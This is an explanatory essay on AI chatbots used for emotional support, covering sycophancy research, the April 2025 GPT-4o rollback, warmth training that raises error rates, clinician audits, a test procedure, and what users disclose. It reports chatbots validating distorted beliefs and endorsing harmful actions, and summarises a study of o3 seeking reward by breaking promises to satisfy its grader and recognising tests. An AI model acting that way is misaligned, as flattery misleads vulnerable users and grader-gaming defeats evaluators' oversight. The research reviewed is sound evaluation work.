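A therapist would be more likely to say something like, "Waiting since Tuesday sounds hard, especially when you already suspect you're the problem. What else could explain it? Has she gone quiet like this before?" This acknowledges the feeling and treats the belief as one explanation among several. The client then tests the belief herself, which is the skill that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to teach. The therapist can be correct without knowing why the sister is silent, mostly by not endorsing more than the evidence supports.

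Acknowledgement can be hard to tell from agreement. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated session in which a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this "a very significant pain" and "quite a heavy burden". All three licensed psychologists who reviewed the session thought the chatbot had made things worse by supporting the belief instead of challenging it, though a lenient reader could take its replies for ordinary listening.

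### Why training favours agreement

Supportive replies can't be tested the way code can, so the easiest score to collect is whether someone liked the reply. Validating replies have an obvious advantage on that score.

Developers usually combine several scores, or reward signals, when they train a chatbot. In the simplest form the total is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where each *r* scores one quality, such as accuracy or user approval, and each *w* is the weight the developer gives it. To take some invented numbers, let a quality score give the therapist's reply 0.8 and the validating reply 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the therapist's reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights it loses by 0.60 to 0.70, and training will now push the model towards validation. Neither reply has changed.

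Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

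OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. The company had therefore used approval both to train the model and to judge the training, which can't reveal that a model has become too eager to please. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment and doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

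A model can also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

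A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. So the effect of the grader's description grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

None of these tasks involved emotional support, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. The GPT-4o update doesn't need such an elaborate explanation either, since training on approval can make a model agreeable even if it has no representation of who is scoring it. The experiment is more relevant to testing chatbots, because a model that adapts to its grader may do well in an evaluation it recognises and worse with a real client. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating one of their set-ups as a test.

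### What warmth training does to accuracy

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its update whether a warm manner makes a model less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the manner. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language, and told it to preserve the meaning and facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

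The researchers checked the new models' warmth with a measure that compares how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer.

Each original model and its warm version then answered questions with known answers. There were 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human marks.

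The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for model and task. For a model that starts with a 10% error rate, an increase of that size means 74% more errors. The average relative increase across the tasks was 60.3%. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages in its results, so 7.43 is the safer figure to quote.

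Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) includes a sample answer about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models' answers describe it as a hoax, but this one, from a warm model, includes the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, wrong beliefs ("I think the answer is London"), or both. The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had said:

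| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

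Sadness made the gap 60% larger, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. Therapists often see sad people who hold mistaken beliefs, a case that trivia tests rarely include.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) were also trained the same way on replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. If fine-tuning alone had caused the errors, the cold models should have shown a similar rise. Warm replies were shorter on average, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful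 requests at similar rates. An evaluator who ran only those standard tests would have missed the problem in nearly all of the warm models.

Many therapy products are general-purpose models given written instructions to be kind. In three models, such instructions alone had the same effect, though it was weaker and less consistent. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

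The experiment has limits. The rewriting may have softened some facts along with the tone, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The cold and warm styles may differ in more than warmth. All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers use more elaborate training, which could reward accuracy and warmth together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they don't know whether that would preserve both accuracy and warmth.

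### Agreement about how people behave

A factual test would miss the validating reply because there is no answer key for what the sister thinks. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters her by contradicting her.

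Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper reports that they endorsed users 48% more than humans did on general requests for advice, and 49% more overall. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the overall figure as "49 percent more likely". The 48% and 49% are probably percentage points. The paper's chart for general advice shows each model's difference from a human rate of 39%, which would put the average model at about 87%. On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

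Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make other repairs. They also rated the replies more highly and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. The design had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite than they would have been alone. The experiments measured intentions straight after a short exchange and did not check whether participants later apologised.

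One experiment varied both the tone and the content of replies, and found that a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth training can make a model more likely to endorse a bad belief, but the endorsement, not the tone, changes the client's mind, so an evaluator has no reason to demand a cold chatbot. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgments just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-written therefore lowers its ratings, as in the empathy experiments, but doesn't prevent the harm.

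Users can't be expected to correct for flattery themselves. *Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that people who recognised flattery still felt drawn to it. It also reports that a chatbot still validates by default if it challenges users only when asked and then goes back to validating them.

### What clinicians found

Iftikhar and colleagues spent 18 months observing seven trained peer counsellors who were trying to make language models deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. The counsellors held 110 sessions with the models, playing the client themselves, and kept improving the instructions. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on public transcripts. From these 137 sessions the researchers drew up 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups:

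| Group | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their own distress ("gaslighting") |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion to build an alliance |
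| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Putting users who can't spot errors at a disadvantage; poor crisis responses; working beyond its competence; abandoning the client |

Too much agreement is only one of the problems listed, and some of the others are challenges done badly. One model kept classifying completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". Another told a counsellor that the counsellor's own actions were contributing to the mental-health problems. Simply training a chatbot to disagree more often might produce more of both errors.

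"Deceptive empathy" is the most disputable group of violations. The psychologist who proposed the term objected to any reply that implies the chatbot has a self, so "I hear you" counts as a violation however helpful the rest of the reply is. Someone who judges empathy by its effect on the recipient would disagree.

The audit shows what can go wrong but doesn't reliably show how often. It has no comparison group of human counsellors, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3. In the simulated sessions, the model wrote only the next reply in a conversation that a human counsellor had conducted, so nobody saw how a client would have reacted.

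*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) reports experiments on models including GPT-4o. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental-health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and critical conditions, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking, which the paper attributes to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same faults. A chatbot can evidently agree too readily with a client's beliefs and still be prejudiced about the client's illness, so a test that only counts agreement would miss the prejudice.

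For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich and colleagues (2025) wrote two scripts of five or six client messages, one about a relationship that the client's family opposed and one about depression and social anxiety. Seventeen licensed therapists and a set of chatbots from May 2024 answered the same messages, and two raters classified what each reply did.

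| Average uses across both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots wrote about 1,415 words on average and the therapists 393. The extra length may explain some of the chatbots' additional suggestions and affirmations, but it makes their shortage of questions more striking. If anything, the scripts put the therapists at a disadvantage, because the client's next message stayed the same whatever the therapists had asked.

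The relationship script also showed a chatbot leaving a one-sided account unchallenged. Pi had only the client's version of an argument, but it told him that he deserved "someone who respects and supports you." One therapist called this risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend. Another pointed out that Pi had not asked how long the couple had been together.

### Which failures persist

Most of the models in these audits have been replaced. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest. It ran 12 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six built for mental health, through a set of tests that included Cheng and colleagues' three collections. On the statements describing harmful actions, about half the models rejected the action less than 50% of the time. The lowest rates were 35.4% for Simpsybot, a mental-health model, and 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

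These figures are not directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 47%, because Xiong and colleagues divide rejections by all replies, while Cheng and colleagues leave out replies that take no clear position. If a model endorses 40 actions, rejects 40 and takes no clear position on 20, its rejection rate is 40% by Xiong and colleagues' method and its endorsement rate is 50% by Cheng and colleagues'. A rejection rate of 36% therefore doesn't mean that the model endorsed the other 64%. Still, models clearly continued to endorse harmful plans after the GPT-4o update, and training a model specially for mental health doesn't reliably prevent this.

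Unequal treatment looks more fixable. Xiong and colleagues compared the quality of emotional support, scored on a five-point scale, across groups defined by race, gender, age, religion and income. GPT-5.1's scores differed by at most 0.04 points between groups, while one specialised model's differed by 0.289. The comparison didn't cover stigma against particular illnesses, which Moore and colleagues had found.

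Models also still avoid conflict. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 counsellor models on simulated clients who resisted the treatment. General-purpose models responded with safe strategies, such as explaining psychology or asking for information, and did not address the resistance. The language model that graded them still gave them the highest marks on most measures. Their simulated clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns. The researchers attribute this to avoidance, but they were also promoting their own counselling system, and the cooperation could instead mean that the models handled the clients well. GPT-4.1 graded the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, so those results may also overrate models that avoid conflict.

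### A short test procedure

A clinic or developer can combine the better features of these studies into a test of its own.

1. **Write conversations of eight or more turns.** Have clinicians supply distorted beliefs of the kind their clients express. In some cases the client should insist after the chatbot first questions the belief. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a similar design for medical facts, keeping only trials in which the model's first answer was right and counting how often it then gave way. Long cases matter because sycophancy tends to get worse as a conversation goes on, according to Dana Calacci, a researcher quoted by Scientific American.

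2. **Give each case two variants.** Remove the sadness in one, to see whether emotion makes the model give in. In the other, make the client's belief well founded (the sister has written to say that she wants no contact). A chatbot that questions this belief just as hard has learned to be contrary.

3. **Check the simulated clients.** A language model playing the client may accept any suggestion at once, which makes the chatbot look skilful. *ODRA* (2026) includes a rating for this fault, called over-agreeability. Test the chatbot with the same instructions and memory settings that real users will get, and make the cases read like ordinary conversations, so that the model is less likely to recognise a test.

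4. **Have clinicians score warmth and correctness separately.** *FIGS* (2026) offers a usable scale for both, from 1 for a pass to 4 for a failure that is central to the reply or persists across turns. The worst turn sets the score, and later hedging doesn't repair it. To judge warmth, raters mentally delete the kind words and ask whether what remains still addresses the person who wrote. The validating reply to the client with the silent sister might get 1 for warmth and 4 for correctness, and the blunt reply the reverse. Averaging would give both 2.5, so a chatbot should have to pass on each score.

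5. **Measure how far the raters agree.** *FIGS* uses quadratic-weighted kappa, κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*<sub>ij</sub>. Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of conversations that one rater scored *i* and another scored *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected if they had scored independently. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, and a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Human raters in *FIGS* reached only about 0.6, so each conversation needs at least two clinicians. A model can help to screen large numbers of conversations once its scores match theirs on the same cases.

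6. **Report the share of cases failed on each score, and use enough cases.** If a chatbot fails none of *n* independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty clean conversations are compatible with a failure in one of every 20.

7. **Repeat the test after every update.** OpenAI had expected its April 2025 release to be a fairly subtle one.

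## What people disclose to a chatbot and what they think protects it

A user can get a chatbot to fix a broken export button while telling it almost nothing about herself. She can change the customer's name to "Customer A", delete the password and cut the program down to the ten lines that fail. If the fault appears only with accented names, an invented name with an accent will reproduce it.

A client whose sister hasn't answered since Tuesday can't leave out the personal details. Without the sister, the silence and her belief that she ruins everything, she would be saying only that something has happened and she is upset, which gives a therapist nothing to work on. Therapy deals with a person's history, relationships, shame and safety, so she has to disclose all of these. Much of this information concerns other people. The sister never agreed to be discussed and will probably never know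 that she was. Clients tell human therapists about their relatives too, but a therapist's duty of confidentiality covers that information.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to sort chat histories that users of companion chatbots had donated. Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. These percentages describe the most revealing conversations of people willing to donate their chats, so they are weak evidence of what the average user discloses.

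### Privacy with ELIZA

People wanted privacy with chatbots almost as soon as chatbots existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist who lets the client do most of the talking. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) gives the example of a rule that matched any sentence saying that a member of the user's family drinks. A second rule could then identify the relative, such as the father. Even this simple program could process private information about people other than the user.

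Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Historians have wondered how far to trust his stories about the women who used ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024) speculate that some of these women may be composites, but they accept that the secretary did use the program and are now fairly sure of her name.

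Weizenbaum also recalls in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that he once suggested rigging the system so that he could examine everyone's conversations with it, say overnight. People accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He doesn't say that he ever carried out the idea.

Weizenbaum took the protest as clear evidence that people were treating the computer as a person, but someone who keeps a diary would object just as strongly to a colleague reading it, without thinking that the diary was a person. A simpler explanation for both the protest and the story about his secretary is that users minded Weizenbaum reading what they wrote and didn't mind the program. Computers of the time almost always printed their output on paper, as Berry (2023) notes in *The Limits of Computation*, so if the existence of a record worried users, it didn't worry them enough to stop.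 The secretary could see the person she wanted to keep out, but people who type into a chatbot at home can't see who else might read what they write.

### Whether people tell a machine more than a person

People might tell a machine things they would hide from a human, because a machine can't be shocked. Early experiments supported this. In a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues, people were more willing to share personal information with an on-screen interviewer when it was presented as a computer than when it was presented as human-operated, according to *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*. *Better Data from AI Users* also lists a 2016 study in which people preferred an animated interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human for less sensitive ones.

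Other studies found no significant difference, or found that people disclosed more to humans. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) draws on three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which each person answered questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that comparisons of this kind found no significant difference in the themes people talked about. Such comparisons are a weak test if the questions set the topics, as they did in those three experiments. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, although in another experiment participants' disclosures to a robot grew over ten conversations in five weeks.

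Better listening may not increase disclosure much either. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared an ordinary robot with one that made small listening noises and one that also used active listening. On the main tests, people disclosed no more information, thoughts or feelings to the attentive robots. A further test for a steady increase across the three versions only just reached significance for information (*p* = 0.049) and feelings (*p* = 0.046).

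In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to therapy. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same each time, but the questioner was a doctor in person, a doctor typing through a computer, or a chatbot. People did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot. Their willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the typing doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot.

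Alsaad and colleagues found that people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor in person, but the difference between the chatbot and a doctor who typed was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract still concludes that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. Many participants apparently didn't believe that the typing doctor was a doctor. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, those with the typing doctor agreed almost as strongly (5.12 out of 7) as those with the chatbot (5.92). Participants also only imagined the consultation, so the experiment did not measure actual disclosure.

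*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured what people wrote. Across two studies, 492 German university students answered increasingly personal questions and received replies that a human or an older Google model had written in advance. Students wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. When they believed it was human, the AI's replies made them feel closer than real human replies did, apparently because those replies contained more self-disclosure. The model had been playing invented students, so its disclosures carried no personal risk. The researchers excluded people with mental-health problems or in treatment, the group most relevant here.

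For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had a mental-health diagnosis and used chatbots for support. One deliberately withheld things from his therapist but told them to ChatGPT because he knew it wouldn't judge him. Another could ask Microsoft's Copilot about sexual anxiety but found the subject very hard to raise even with a doctor. Shame was also a prominent theme in the interviews that Vecchione (2025) describes in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, where people told chatbots things they couldn't comfortably tell anyone else, sometimes including a therapist.

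These findings are compatible. The experiments estimate an average effect across everyone recruited, while the interviewees had already chosen to confide in a chatbot. If some people disclose more to a chatbot than to a person and others disclose less, the average can be close to zero. The experiments also compare a chatbot with a person who is available. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees turned to a chatbot during a family conflict because she faced a wait of four months or more for professional help, and her alternative was to tell nobody.

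### What users believe protects them

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used a chatbot for mental-health support at least once a month, and asked what they thought happened to what they told it. The interviews took place in August and September 2024 and lasted about 45 minutes each. The study was about general-purpose chatbots, though two participants named only Replika, the companion app. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

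Seven of the 21 people believed that HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) or similar rules protected their conversations, but HIPAA generally doesn't cover chatbots of this kind. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have the laws that go with it. A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists assumed that the terms she had clicked through for ChatGPT gave her the same protection.

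Seventeen users had only a vague idea of how companies might store or use their messages, and 13 said they never read privacy policies. Yet most were concerned about privacy, with 13 worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might get hold of their chats and five worried about hackers. None wanted to stop using the chatbot.

Ten participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates or by disguising the story. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of "a 65-year-old woman in a book". The paper lists her as a woman aged 65 to 74, so the disguise revealed her sex and perhaps her exact age. The other 11 took no precautions, some for more than one reason. Seven said that relief now mattered more than possible harm later, five thought that resistance was pointless, and five hoped that their data would help other people.

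Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability. A therapist offers both, so users may assume that a kind chatbot does too. This is plausible, and participants did praise the chatbots as personal and non-judgemental. But the people quoted as believing in legal protection give other reasons, such as the database or the click-through terms, so the link to empathy is largely the researchers' interpretation.

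The second conclusion, termed "intangible vulnerability", is that people recognise their disclosures are deeply personal but struggle to imagine how anyone could exploit them, so they guard more concrete information more carefully. One man had talked to a chatbot about his weight and self-image because he didn't want to burden his wife with them. He was alarmed by the thought of hackers getting a credit card number or the name of his children's school, but he expected anyone who stole his chats to be disappointed.

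The man isn't necessarily being irrational, because card fraud may well be more likely than misuse of his emotional disclosures. Kwesi and colleagues didn't measure how often such misuse happens, so they can't show that participants ranked the risks wrongly. Another participant felt less safe the further she went into her feelings, but carried on because she thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Correcting people's beliefs might therefore change their behaviour less than we'd hope. Vecchione found that knowledge and concern varied separately, with some well-informed users unworried and some worried users knowing very little.

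### Confiding without believing that the chatbot cares

If people confided only because they mistook a chatbot for a caring person, a reminder that it is a machine might be enough to protect them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, found evidence against this. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 21 US adults who had at some point felt empathy from a chatbot, and asked them what empathy meant. The answers had five components:

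| Component | What participants meant by it | Did they find it in chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping a person's thoughts, situation and feelings | Yes |
| Resonating | Feeling what the person feels | No |
| Caring | Being genuinely concerned about the person | No |
| Expressing | Showing support through words and tone | Yes |
| Helping | Giving useful advice, or a challenge when one is needed | Yes |

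Resonating and caring are close to what psychologists call affective and motivational empathy, and Yirmiya and Fonagy also say language models lack both. Almost all the participants agreed that a chatbot only simulates human empathy. Almost all also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma.

Feeling understood was a major reason people disclosed more. One man said that a chatbot had identified reasons for his feelings that he had never mentioned, which made him feel less alone and more willing to explain what had happened to him. A woman whose father had died valued the chatbot's recall of their earlier conversations about him. This recall encouraged further disclosure, and it required the system to store what she had already said.

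According to the paper's abstract, understanding and helpfulness encourage these disclosures. In the interviews, however, people's accounts of what they shared mostly concern understanding and expressing. The evidence for helpfulness is weaker and consists of people giving more background to get better advice. When chatbots offered sympathy instead of fixing an error, a few participants felt manipulated, and one said it made her less open.

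One man found it easier to say embarrassing things to a program because it had no real empathy. But the woman who had lost her father said she would be less willing to discuss her trauma if the chatbot seemed too robotic. Reminding users that they are talking to a program could therefore make some more candid and others more cautious.

A few participants also assumed that an empathic chatbot would protect their data better. One said he would share more with a product built for emotional support, because he would expect its makers to put security first. This is more direct evidence for the confusion that Kwesi and colleagues describe, though his inference came from the product's stated purpose as much as from its manner. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy. (The paper's discussion section says "almost all", which its own scale defines as at least 75%, but the results say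 "most", or 55% to 74%.)

Cao and colleagues recommend that a chatbot not probe for further personal details when someone only wants to be heard. This would limit what the system collects, but it conflicts with good therapy. Chatbots already ask fewer questions than therapists do, and one that asked "What is it that you can't do any more?" would give better support but also collect more personal information. When a chatbot does need more detail, Cao and colleagues suggest that it explain why the detail matters and let the user decline, which is a reasonable compromise.

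### What small interview studies can show

Both teams found no new themes after 17 interviews and then held four more to check. This is a sensible way to find the range of people's beliefs, but not to measure how common each belief is. The 21 people in Kwesi and colleagues' study came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and such people are probably younger and more at ease with technology than most. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of users, finding seven who believed HIPAA protected their disclosures would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 57%.

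The interviews can't establish causes either. Cao and colleagues spoke only to people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, so they had no comparison group. Great distress might lead someone both to disclose more and to find the replies more understanding, without either causing the other. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test in experiments. Both studies also relied on participants' own accounts of what they did, without checking chat logs. The studies aren't fully independent, since two researchers worked on both and recruited from the same website.

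A small study can still refute a general claim. A few credible cases are enough to show that people can confide in a chatbot while believing that it feels nothing, or that some users wrongly think a health-privacy law protects them. Anyone designing a consent form can act on that without knowing whether the share is 15% or 57%.

### What a model can infer from what nobody said

Users who leave out their names assume that the remaining text is safe, but a language model can often infer facts that the text doesn't state. Suppose someone writes, "I put my scrubs in the wash and tried to sleep before the school bus came." A model will predict the next sentence better if its internal state reflects that the writer probably works nights in a hospital and has a child. It learns such connections from millions of documents, without needing to be trained to profile people. Anyone who has the text can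 then ask a model what the writer's job is.

Conditions can be inferred in the same way, by combining weak clues. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common it is among people with the condition than among people without it. Then

odds after the clues = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where each *L* is the likelihood ratio of one clue. To use invented numbers, suppose 2% of users have a condition, which is odds of about 0.02. Three clues with ratios of 5, 4 and 3 multiply those odds by 60, to about 1.2, or a probability of 55%. None of the clues says much alone. The formula assumes that they are independent, and real clues overlap (people who sleep badly also tend to be tired). If the three together were worth only 20, the probability would be 29%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but its training rewards guesses that behave roughly like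 it.

Researchers already build models for this purpose. Purohit and Heuer describe several, including MentaLLaMA, which its developers trained on social-media posts that experts had labelled for signs of mental-health problems, and which also generates reasons for its classifications. They caution that researchers have mostly tested such systems on benchmarks and short artificial scenarios, so good scores don't show that the systems can reliably diagnose a particular person. The man's feeling that a chatbot knew his unspoken reasons doesn't prove accuracy either, since a sufficiently general guess will fit many people.

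An employer or insurer might act on an inference even if it is wrong. The inference can also be made after the conversation, because someone who obtains an old transcript can analyse it with a newer model than the one the user was talking to.

### One disclosure, item by item

Suppose a user types these three invented sentences:

"I can't do this any more. Since my husband, Daniel Marsh, lost his driving licence in March, I've driven him to his night shifts at Millbrook Hospital and then lain awake until it's time to get up and teach. Last night our nine-year-old asked if I'm going away again like when she was a baby. Nobody knows I've started drinking too."

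A direct identifier names someone outright. An indirect identifier narrows down who someone is, especially in combination with others.

| Type | Words in the message | What they give away |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifier | "Daniel Marsh" | The husband's full name |
| Indirect identifier | "my husband" | The writer's link to a named man |
| Indirect identifier | "lost his driving licence in March" | An event that colleagues or neighbours may remember |
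| Indirect identifier | "night shifts at Millbrook Hospital" | His employer and hours, and roughly where the family lives |
| Indirect identifier | "teach" | The writer's occupation |
| Indirect identifier | "nine-year-old", "she" | The child's age and sex |
| Inference | "drinking too" | The husband drinks, and may have lost his licence for it |
| Inference | "go away again like when she was a baby" | The writer may have been in hospital with a mental illness after the birth |
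| Inference | "can't do this any more", "lain awake", "go away" | The writer may be depressed, and possibly suicidal |
| Inference | The night-time drive and the drinking | The child may be alone during the drive, or in a car with a driver who has been drinking |
| Third party | The husband | His name, job, lost licence and probable drinking |
| Third party | The daughter | Her age, her fear and her mother's earlier absence |

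The writer never gives her own name. The only person she names hasn't agreed to this, and her daughter is too young to agree. Some of the inferences may be false. For example, the writer may have gone away to look after a dying parent, and "too" may mean only that she drinks as well as lying awake.

She could leave out her husband's name, the hospital and the month without necessarily getting a worse reply from the chatbot. A simple search for his name would then not find the conversation, but a colleague might still recognise him if they know which night worker at the hospital can't drive at the moment and is married to a teacher. She has to keep the drinking, the earlier absence and the child's question, because a therapist would want to ask about them first. If she removes those too, little remains except "I can't do this any more", and the chatbot has to guess what "this" is.

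## Where a disclosure goes once it is typed

The teacher who wrote about her husband, Daniel Marsh, left her own name out of the message. That may hide her from a stranger who finds the text, but the company that runs the chatbot knows whose account it came from. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated September 10, lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, device, time zone and general location among the data the company collects.

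### From the phone to the company's servers

Anyone who can unlock her phone, possibly including her husband, can probably open the app and read the conversation. The app encrypts the message on its way to the company, but an ordinary service decrypts it on arrival so the model can process it. From then on, the company is technically able to read it.

The model turns the text into tokens and produces a reply without changing its internal numbers, so the model itself retains nothing. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the service stores the text and feeds it back to the model with each new message. The three largest companies have different rules for how long they store it. The table gives their rules for personal accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (updated November 2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026) and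 Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (undated help page).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary saved chat | Stays until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Off the company's systems within 30 days | Off the company's systems within 30 days | Gone from the user's saved activity |
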